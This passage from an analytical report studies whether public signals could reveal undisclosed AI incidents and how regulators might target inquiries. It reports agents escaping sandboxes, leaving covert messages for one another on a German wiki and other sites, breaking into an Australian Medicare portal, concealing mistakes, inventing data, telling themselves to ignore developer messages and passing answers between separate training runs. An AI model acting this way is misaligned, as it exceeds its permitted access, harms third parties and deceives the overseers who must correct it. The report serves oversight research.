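| Irregular's tests: Google's model | May | Late July | 18 September | Seven to eight weeks | Google, in a Bloomberg report |
| Takeover of OpenAI's internal system | Early July | 5 July | Late August | About seven weeks | OpenAI |
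| Hugging Face attack | 8 to 13 July | 19 July | 21 July | Two days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Six incidents of misbehaviour at OpenAI | From October 2025 | Not stated | 16 September | Up to 11 months for the oldest | OpenAI |

### A message board on a German wiki

DSEWiki, short for Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki, is a 25-year-old site for German programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In May 2026 AI agents started leaving messages on it for one another. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* explains that the agents were working through timed rounds of questions about American statistics. The task didn't mention other agents, but many agents got the same questions, so an agent that had answered one could leave the answer for those that got it later.

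Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, discovered the messages in late August with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes their method. After the Hugging Face attack, they wondered whether other agents had left evidence on the internet. One of the ways they looked was to ask a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write on when its developer meant it only to read. The list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. The researchers ran a script to probe each category and asked Kimi for specific examples. The second wiki it named was one where agents had made test edits on 11 May.

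The researchers worked out where a poorly contained agent could leave text, then searched those places. Their search did not depend on any change in OpenAI's conduct, such as delayed model releases or resignations.

The agents first wrote to DSEWiki on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and began deleting their pages. Activity surged on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. According to iXBT's *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026), the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created almost 400. They also overwrote the site's front page nine times. The activity stopped on 22 June.

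The moderator had deleted so much that the researchers had to rebuild many pages from the wiki's edit history. The history omits very short edits, so some pages are lost and any count of the messages is probably a little low.

### How many messages, and until when

Published counts of the messages range from 15,000 to nearly 20,000, and most of the difference seems to come from what each writer counted. noze reports about 18,000 messages on several wikis, roughly 17,000 of them edits to DSEWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) also reports roughly 17,000 for DSEWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) and the German news agency dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* attribute all 18,000 to DSEWiki.

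The lower figure, "more than 15,000", is compatible with 17,000. It appears in Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, and in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which summarises Reuters. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI of "nearly 20,000" posts, which looks like generous rounding. The sources that give a number of names all put it at more than 3,700.

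Sources also disagree on the end date. Ars Technica's figure of six weeks fits the period from 11 May to 22 June. Willison's timeline adds a last flurry of edits, on a different topic, on 1 and 2 July. That extends the period to nearly eight weeks, which may explain why others wrote of two months. The July edits also mean that if OpenAI shut down the agents in June, it did not stop every agent that could reach the wiki.

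### Whose agents they were

The researchers could read only what the agents had posted, so they had to infer who was running them. The agents' chains of thought, which would have shown much more about why they acted as they did, were on OpenAI's computers.

About half of the names the agents chose for themselves referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". These names are a useful lead but weak proof, since anyone can type a name and a hoaxer would choose names like these. noze reports that 98.5 per cent of the DSEWiki edits came from internet addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. The addresses are consistent with OpenAI being the source but don't identify it, because Azure has many other customers.

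Visits to the site were stronger evidence. iXBT dates the first visits from addresses linked to OpenAI to 21 June. In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quotes the researchers' conclusion that OpenAI found out and that "a day later, agent activity plummeted". Hardly anyone had a reason to look at a dormant German wiki in June, and nobody had yet written about the agents. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. If they had stopped for an unrelated reason on a random day in that month, the chance of their stopping the day after the first visit would have been about one in 30.

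This argument depends on the visits coming before the shutdown, but noze's timeline puts visits from 33 OpenAI addresses on 26 June, four days after the activity ended. Both dates may be right if one or two people looked on 21 June and more of their colleagues did later that week. The visits could also have come from automated software at OpenAI rather than employees, but it would then be harder to explain why the agents stopped.

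OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. The researchers had correctly attributed them to the company without its help.

### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI has not said when it learned of the incident. The visits suggest that someone there knew by 21 June, or 26 June at the latest. Reuters' inside sources said that officials had learned of it "weeks" before the report of 4 September, which suggests July or August. Engineers may have stopped the agents in June without telling senior staff, who heard about it later. The disclosure lag is 75 days if counted from 21 June, but it could be less than half that if "weeks" is taken literally. On 9 September, Blumenthal asked OpenAI for the date it learned of the incident.

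The evidence was on public websites for more than three months before anybody outside OpenAI recognised it. A company could therefore reasonably have expected nobody to find it, although Willison could see no sense in a cover-up when the evidence was public.

OpenAI's explanation is that it handled the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to do what people intended, rather than as a security incident like the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly count as either. These reasons explain the silence in June fairly well, since the messages might then have looked like an odd kind of spam. They are less convincing after 21 July,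 because by then OpenAI knew that another group of agents had used a shared message board to plan a real attack.

The outside review of the Hugging Face attack could not have revealed the wiki. Its three researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and earlier training incidents were outside their scope. Representative Casar (2026) gives a wider period, 26 June to 13 July, but even that began after the main activity had ended.

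### What volunteers found next

The researchers published their data, and other people used it to search for more signs of agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He had results within hours. A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers soon listed at least 14 sites with likely agent activity.

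Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's class wiki between May and July. They also exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics on some simple text-sharing sites. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left their queries in a log that anyone could read.

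These finds are much harder to attribute than the messages on DSEWiki. Most consist of a handful of posts, and Axios noted that many had no independent confirmation and that volunteers had not traced most of the sites to any company. The main evidence is that the posts resemble those on DSEWiki. After 4 September anybody could have copied the style from the published data, so a post is convincing only if a reliable record shows that it predates the publication. Searching for resemblances is also biased towards finding more of the same swarm, and would probably miss another developer's agents, which might choose different names.

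OpenAI said its wider review had found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and TechSpot described the newly found activity as closer to spam than to hacking. The number of sites is therefore a poor measure of how serious the episode was.

A site's owner can detect such activity better than a volunteer can, because it has complete server logs. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the attack on the tool failed, and that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, discovered and reported the activity.

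### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face and Wikimedia noticed the agents, but the affected organisation in Australia did not. On 18 June, American time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts four government systems that the model reached that month.

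Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of "billions" of old runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about it on 24 September.

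The announcement came 98 days after the break-in. For the first 55 days, as far as the documents show, nobody knew about the break-in. For the next 29, OpenAI knew but had told neither the public nor the agency, and the break-in was clearly an undisclosed incident only in this period. For the last 14, the agency also knew but the public did not. OpenAI was not solely responsible for that final delay, since an Australian official wrote on 18 September that he would ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

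OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of the break-in, as reported in the press, but it had not found the break-in for about two thirds of that time. The total could mislead anyone looking for signals, because before the discovery OpenAI could not have been hiding the break-in or making product or policy decisions in response to it.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agency a full account, and accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. Bot Mutiny also cites a Guardian report in which Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, said Altman did not mention the break-in when they met earlier in September. OpenAI also left the break-in out when it published six other incidents on 16 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* offers an innocent reason for that omission. OpenAI's new reporting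 rules put cases affecting a third party on a slower track, and the six published incidents came from the faster ones.

### One faulty test at four developers

Irregular is a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. In late July it told developers that models had broken into real systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular later confirmed that the break-ins at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of the same issue. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, saying the models' instructions described a simulation although the models could reach the real internet. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic's disclosure put the earliest of its three in April.

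For estimating a base rate, these break-ins are closer to one incident than to four. Anyone who took the four announcements to mean that four developers had separately lost control of their models would overestimate how often that happens.

The four disclosures, by contrast, were separate decisions, though the companies had received much the same news at about the same time. Anthropic went public within nine days of starting the review in which it found its break-ins. Google confirmed on 18 September, about seven weeks after Anthropic, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Similar incidents can therefore be disclosed after very different delays, and much of the difference probably comes from the developer. Some of it may be justified by the time each company needed to identify and warn the owners of the affected systems.

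Outsiders could have suspected Google before September. The Next Web reported in August that Irregular was behind the incidents at the other three companies, and anyone who then asked which other developers used the same supplier would have been led to Google. Nothing about Google's releases or staff that summer is known to have raised the same suspicion.

### What OpenAI disclosed without being caught

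OpenAI itself revealed the GitHub episode, but the evidence had been public for weeks. An unreleased model, designed to work for long periods on a single task, had posted its results as a contribution to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The commentator thezvi notes that the next six records in the contest used the model's contribution, and that one of them, submitted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, credited it directly. People were reading the contribution and building on it, but nobody outside OpenAI is known to have recognised it as the work of an escaped model. Useful code on GitHub does not stand out the way thousands of messages from strangers on a dead wiki do.

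*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data. An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions in its own working summaries to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. In another case, models used an internal software store to pass answers between training runs that should have been separate.

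Most of this could not have left a trace outside the company. Even the uploaded files would have meant nothing to anyone who found them. OpenAI has not said when it discovered each case, so the 11-month lag for the oldest is an upper limit on how long it knew about that case before disclosing it. Some of the six may have gone undiscovered for most of that time.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced deadlines for such reports: six business days for a case that is ready for disclosure, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases. The deadlines should shorten some delays. But they apply only after an employee flags a case, and the most serious cases are the most likely to involve third parties and get a longer deadline.

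### Which signals appeared beforehand

A fair test counts only signals that appeared after the developer knew of an incident and before the public did. The next table includes only those signals, and it omits Anthropic's break-ins because the company disclosed them quickly. "None known" means only that nothing has come to light. For example, nobody seems to have published a count of OpenAI's or Google's security job advertisements that summer.

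| Incident | Delay or pause | Framework change | Departure | Hiring surge | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post | None known | Compliance document, May | None known | None known | None known |
| German wiki | Training pause, announced 18 August | Rewrite, announced 18 August | None known | None known | Reuters' sources, on the day of disclosure |
| Takeover of OpenAI's system | The same pause | The same rewrite | None known | None known | None known |
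| Medicare portal | The same pause | The same rewrite | None known | None known | Reuters' sources; a remark to Time |
| Google's break-ins | None with a known date | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Six incidents at OpenAI | The same pause | The same rewrite | One in February, over advertising | None known | Reuters' sources; a remark to Time |

OpenAI's announcement of 18 August accounts for most of the occupied cells, but the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability were enough to explain both the pause and the rewrite. The announcement looks like a strong signal in hindsight because OpenAI was then keeping quiet about the takeover of its internal system and, probably, the wiki. It had also documented the Medicare break-in no more than a week or so earlier. The Medicare review cannot have been the original cause, though, because OpenAI had begun restricting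 its research systems in July.

OpenAI had written that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. One careful reader, thezvi, correctly took this as an admission that the company had some alignment problems. But thezvi inferred this more from what OpenAI wrote than from the pause or the rewrite, and did not identify a particular event.

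Leaks were somewhat more useful. By 9 September Time magazine had quoted an OpenAI employee who said that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", which OpenAI's disclosures over the next few weeks confirmed. Reuters' sources also described a wider pattern of agent activity. Neither account named a model or a system beyond the wiki, so an outsider could not have found the Medicare break-in from them. They were good evidence that more incidents existed, though the Hugging Face attack had already made that likely.

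The closest thing to a specific warning was a footnote in OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar, who had asked that month, among other things, how often its models had reached the internet without permission. The footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. Casar objected on 2 September, two days before the researchers published. The footnote may not refer to the wiki, but it gave a specific period to ask about, which a pause or a resignation could not. OpenAI wrote it only because Casar had asked a direct question.

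### Why some matches are worthless

The longer a developer keeps an incident quiet, the more likely it is that some unrelated signal will appear in the meantime. If signals arrive at random, on average once every five weeks, the chance of at least one during a lag of *L* days is

P = 1 − e^(−*L*/35)

By this calculation, the chance of at least one signal is 6 per cent for the two-day lag after the Hugging Face attack, 71 per cent for Medicare's 43 days, 88 per cent for the wiki's 75 days, and more than 99.9 per cent for a lag of 11 months. A signal is almost certain during the longest lags, so finding one is not evidence that the incident caused it. February's resignation over advertising is in the table only because OpenAI's oldest incident happened so early.

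OpenAI also had no incident-free period that summer from which to calculate a likelihood ratio. If its staff noticed the GitHub post by mid-May, the company knew of at least one undisclosed incident at all times from then until 24 September, so any signal of a hidden incident in those 19 weeks would count as correct.

### Signals with no known incident behind them

Between February and mid-July 2026, five events at Anthropic could have been read as signs of a hidden incident. The head of its safeguards research team resigned, and the company dropped its commitment to pause, withdrew Claude Fable 5, revised its safety policy again, and advertised for 32 safety and security specialists. None of these events can have been a response to its models' break-ins, because Anthropic did not yet know about any of them. The known causes, such as the export-control order behind the Fable 5 withdrawal,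 were unrelated to any incident inside the company.

Anyone who had taken these signals as proof of a hidden break-in would have seemed right on 30 July, but only by luck, as would anyone who had relied on the Fable 5 withdrawal alone. A dataset that did not account for when the developer found out would count all five as successes.

No one has reported a comparable signal from Anthropic during the nine days or less when it did know. Nor has anyone reported one from OpenAI between mid-May and 20 July, apart from a compliance document prompted by new laws. OpenAI was keeping the GitHub episode quiet during that period and probably knew about the wiki for the last month of it. On this evidence, the company with more to hide showed fewer signs of trouble, which is the opposite of what one would expect if delays, departures and framework changes were good indicators. But two companies over a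 few months are not enough to establish a rule, and journalists may have paid more attention to Anthropic.

Whether Anthropic's signals were false alarms also depends on what counts as a serious incident. In the spring, the company found that it had accidentally trained some models on their reasoning, but it did not say so publicly until 31 August. If that counts as serious, some of the five signals would be possible successes, though nothing connects them with the training fault.

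More signals with no known incident behind them appeared later in the year, including Coxon's resignation in September and Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining. An incident that explains either one could still come to light.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Outsiders identified none of the six incidents in the second table from indirect signals before someone disclosed them. With so few cases, this is only limited evidence against such signals, because even if they could reveal 39 per cent of such incidents, there would be a 5 per cent chance of missing all six.

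The six are also not independent. The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review its old test runs, OpenAI to review the runs in which it found the Medicare break-in, and four researchers to start searching the web. Their report on the wiki led OpenAI to promise reporting rules, which it published 11 days later along with the six incidents. Most of that summer's disclosures therefore followed from one break-in at a company that kept good logs and chose to disclose it. In an ordinary year, fewer people would have been searching, so the same incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer and outsiders might have had more use for signals. The attack was also an obvious explanation for every pause and policy change that followed, so signals may work better in a year without such an attack.

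Hindsight affects the choice of signals too. OpenAI's pause on 18 August stands out because people now know what else the company was dealing with. Nobody wrote down a list of signals in January 2026 and scored it at the end of the year, so the number of false alarms an observer would have raised at the time is unknown.

The largest gap in the record is the incidents that are still hidden. Many of the known cases involve a model accessing someone else's system, because those cases leave traces and victims. OpenAI's long-horizon model mostly escaped to report that it had finished its work, and thezvi notes that a model that escaped for another reason might not have announced itself. Signals would be most useful for incidents that leave no traces outside the company, but the 2026 record contains few of those. The public knows about the clearest example, the takeover of OpenAI's internal system,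 because OpenAI chose to include it in a report on something else.

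## How regulators could use signals to choose whom to question

A regulator can question a developer without first proving from outside that it is hiding an incident. The regulator needs only enough evidence to decide which developer to question and how hard to press. A *targeted inquiry* is a question, document demand or inspection that a regulator directs at one developer because of specific evidence. An 18 per cent chance of a hidden incident might justify sending a letter of inquiry, though it would be a poor basis for an accusation. The law in both the EU and the United States requires little evidence before a regulator may send such a letter.

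### Powers under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission can question a developer without suspecting it of anything. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they are complying. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, but it does not have to state a suspicion. A delayed release could therefore prompt a request if the questions concerned a duty in the Act, such as reporting serious incidents.

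An alert from the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts requires more. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send one if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, and it may include information it gathered itself. At least a simple majority of members (31 if every seat is filled) must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. A credible leak about a named model might be enough for an alert, but a late release and a resignation probably would not be, because they do not identify a risk from a particular model.

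The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this as the next stage when the answers to a request are insufficient or the panel has sent an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows evaluators to demand access to model weights, the computers that host the model and anything else the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

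These powers have two gaps. The Commission can evaluate how a model behaves now, but the evidence of a past incident is in logs and messages, and the Act does not let the Commission search a developer's offices for them. The Act also may not cover incidents that stay inside the company. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission had no right to ask about the July takeover of its internal system.

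The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to companies that had not published the training-data summaries the Act requires and had not joined informal talks about compliance.

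The training-data requests are a real example of using a public signal to choose whom to question, since anyone can see that a company has not published a summary. But a missing summary is a far better signal than a delayed model, because failing to publish a summary may itself be illegal.

The safety questions became narrower over the autumn. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed to the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission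 had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

### American powers

US federal agencies need no more evidence than the Commission does. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered salt producers to report on how they were obeying an earlier order, and the companies objected that the FTC was merely fishing for violations. The Supreme Court upheld the order, holding that an agency may investigate on suspicion that someone is breaking the law, or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not". The agency must have authority over the subject, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant, but a court would not require the agency to calculate how strongly a signal points to an incident.

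The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. To issue one, it needs reason to believe that the recipient has relevant material, but it doesn't need reason to believe that the recipient has broken the law. It can also order several companies to answer the same questions. *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm* (Jacobs) describes orders of this kind that it sent to chatbot makers in September 2025.

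CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC's authority depends on a link to consumers, so it has a clear reason to ask whether a company that advertised strong safeguards was hiding their failure. Its case would be weaker if the incident harmed nobody outside the company and contradicted none of the company's public statements.

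California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has general subpoena powers, and California's courts apply much the same test as *Morton Salt*. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of an inquiry that went beyond the Hugging Face attack. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice also invited the public to send in what they knew. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

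On 16 November, about seven weeks later, Bonta sued. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested that figure, and it may include minor cases, but outsiders could not have derived such a count from release dates and resignations. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. If he was referring to OpenAI's response to the subpoena, even a formal demand had left large gaps.

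Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, not its frontier AI law, SB 53. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, no power to demand documents or inspect a developer. The attorney general can sue for violations of SB 53 but has to rely on his general powers to investigate them. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois can likewise rely on subpoena powers in consumer-protection law. Arnold and Llerena find that existing state reporting laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and argue that legislators should give authorities investigative powers to obtain the rest.

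Congress can demand information on any subject on which it could legislate, even without grounds for suspicion. But committees issue subpoenas, and the majority party normally controls the committees. OpenAI could refuse to answer Representatives Casar and Ryan because their letter was not a subpoena. From January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, committees could subpoena the company for the same information.

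None of these authorities is known to have begun its inquiry because of a delay, a resignation or a hiring surge. They acted after developers disclosed incidents or outsiders found them. The law would let them start earlier, but it is harder to decide when that would be worthwhile.

### A ladder of four steps

A regulator could respond to evidence in four steps, each more demanding than the last.

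| Step | What the regulator does | Evidence that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Saves policies, release dates and job advertisements, and writes down its estimate | None |
| Narrow written question | Asks whether a defined kind of incident occurred in a defined period | A signal with no good ordinary explanation |
| Document demand | Obtains alerts, incident logs and reports to managers | A specific leak, a trace or an inconsistent answer |
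| Inspection | Sends experts to examine systems and interview staff | Strong evidence, and a reason to doubt the documents |

Monitoring takes few resources because the material is public. Recording each estimate when it is made is useful because the records would eventually show how many false alarms the regulator had raised.

The written question should be narrow enough that a false answer is clearly false. For example, a regulator could ask whether any model entered a system without permission between 1 May and 31 August and, if so, when and whose system it was. A broad question such as "Have you had any safety problems?" lets the company respond with a general statement about its commitment to safety. OpenAI's footnote about May and June came in response to Casar's direct question about models reaching the internet.

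If the answer is yes, the regulator will need details. Arnold and Llerena list questions that would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long detection took and whether the developer had seen anything similar before. To answer the last question honestly, OpenAI would have had to mention the takeover in early July.

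Inspections are most useful when the inspectors do not depend on the company's goodwill. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face attack and gave the investigators only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that such groups want to stay on good terms with a company because it can end their access. A regulator with legal powers does not need the company's permission, though it may have fewer people who understand what they are inspecting. Christoph describes the EU unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

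### When a step is worth its cost

A step is worth taking when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of a serious undisclosed incident, *V* is the value of finding it and *C* is the cost of the step, including the developer's time. The threshold is therefore *C*/*V*. Suppose, with invented values, that finding an incident is worth 8, a letter costs 1, a document demand costs 3 and an inspection costs 5. The thresholds are then 12.5 per cent for the letter, 37.5 per cent for the documents and 62.5 per cent for the inspection.

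The next table applies these thresholds to the invented estimates from earlier sections, which all started from a base rate of 10 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability of an incident | *p* × *V* | Most demanding step worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal considered | 10% | 0.8 | Monitoring |
| A delay | 18% | 1.5 | Letter |
| A delay and an independent framework revision | 25% | 2.0 | Letter |
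| A leak with a likelihood ratio of 6 | 40% | 3.2 | Document demand |
| A leak with a likelihood ratio of 20 | 69% | 5.5 | Inspection |

The right response to a signal depends on the base rate. If the base rate were 1 per cent, a delay would not justify a letter, and the stronger leak would justify only a letter. If it were 30 per cent, a delay would justify a document demand, and the regulator should write to every developer every quarter, even without a signal.

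The calculation so far assumes that every step finds the incident if there is one. Suppose instead that a company with something to hide admits it in only half of cases. The threshold for a letter doubles to 25 per cent, and a delay on its own no longer justifies one. That is a good reason to attach penalties to false answers. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Christoph gives a lower limit of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for failures to answer, but the original text of the article applies the higher one to them too.)

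A regulator may do better to start with a letter even when the evidence passes the threshold for an inspection. After the stronger leak, a letter that works half the time has an expected gain of 0.69 × 0.5 × 8 − 1, or about 1.8, compared with about 0.5 for an inspection that always works. If the company denies everything, the probability of an incident falls from 69 to 53 per cent, because an innocent company would certainly deny it and a guilty one would do so half the time. At 53 per cent, a demand for documents is still worthwhile, but an inspection is not. Escalating one step at a time can therefore save the regulator from an inspection that isn't worthwhile, provided that it first orders the company to preserve its records.

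The value of finding an incident varies far more than the burden of a letter. The vulnerable Medicare portal stayed online for about five weeks after OpenAI had documented the break-in, and an honest answer to a regulator's question in late August could have led to a fix more than two weeks sooner. If the incident were a stolen model or an agent still operating outside its developer's control, *V* might be 40 instead of 8, which would lower the threshold for an inspection to 12.5 per cent. A regulator should therefore act on weaker evidence when the suspected incident is more dangerous or still going on.

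### Tips and data screening at the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has years of experience deciding whom to investigate on incomplete evidence. In the year to September 2024 it received about 25,000 tips through its whistleblower programme, more than 14,000 of them from two people. By then the programme had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The SEC pays only for information that leads to a successful case, so all 444 had given it something useful, but it must have received far more tips that were no use.

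The SEC also screens company accounts by computer. One of its programmes looks for companies that adjust their earnings per share to meet analysts' forecasts. The agency does not publish its tests, but academic research suggests one. Earnings of 12.4 cents a share round down to 12, while 12.5 cents round up to 13. The digit after the decimal point should be a 4 about a tenth of the time, so a company whose earnings almost never have a 4 there may be nudging its figures upwards.

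In September 2020 the SEC announced the programme's first two cases. The flooring company Interface paid $5 million and the bank Fulton Financial paid $1.5 million, neither admitting nor denying the findings. At least three more companies had settled by early 2023. The agency has not said how many innocent companies its screen flagged, but it would flag some by chance. Over 40 quarters, an honest company has a 1.5 per cent chance of never reporting a 4, so about 59 of 4,000 honest companies would look suspicious on this test.

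Screening works for the SEC because thousands of companies file accounts in the same format. There are only a handful of AI developers, and they publish policies and release notes in whatever form they like, so a similar screen would have little comparable data to work with. The tip programme is a better model for an AI regulator, since one engineer's account can be useful however few developers there are.

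### Open sources at the nuclear watchdog

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a problem more like an AI regulator's. It checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it looks for activities they have not declared. Its analysts compare states' declarations with scientific papers, news reports, trade data and commercial satellite images.

In 2004, for example, IAEA analysts read papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority that pointed to unreported work with uranium. After the agency asked about the work and inspectors visited, Egypt acknowledged that it had failed to report some material and experiments. In February 2005 the IAEA called the repeated failures a matter of concern, but found that what its inspectors had seen was consistent with Egypt's explanation. The papers had correctly pointed to undeclared work, but it would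 have been a mistake to treat them as proof of a weapons programme.

The IAEA's rules also support asking before inspecting. Many states have accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but under it the agency must normally let a state explain an inconsistency in its declaration before requesting access, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the access. More aggressive steps can fail. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

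The agency does not publish how often its open-source leads turn out to be right, so its record cannot be used to estimate a likelihood ratio. Its analysts can also compare what they read with a formal declaration. AI regulators lack this advantage because frontier developers declare very little about their internal testing that a paper or job advertisement could contradict.

### Objections to targeting

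If postponing a model brings a letter from a regulator, a safety team that wants another month of tests will face one more argument for launching on time. Regulators should be especially careful not to discourage decisions like OpenAI's to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company found a problem, held the model back and said why. A short letter is unlikely to change such decisions, since answering it is far less of a burden than delaying a flagship model, but a 50-page demand for documents might. A regulator can reduce the harm by sending nothing more than a letter when a delay is the only signal, and by asking about incidents instead of the delay. It could also ask the same question of competitors that launched on time, since one of them may have had an incident and launched anyway.

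Companies will also learn to manage their signals, so a regulator should expect delays and policy changes to become less informative once companies know it is watching. They can stop announcing release dates, revise their frameworks on a fixed timetable and reassign engineers instead of advertising for new ones. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps its formula for selecting returns to audit secret to prevent taxpayers from adapting in this way. An AI regulator would find secrecy harder to maintain because there are so few developers, and their lawyers could work out from a few letters what had prompted them. Evidence that companies do not control, such as server logs on other people's sites and employees' accounts, will remain more informative.

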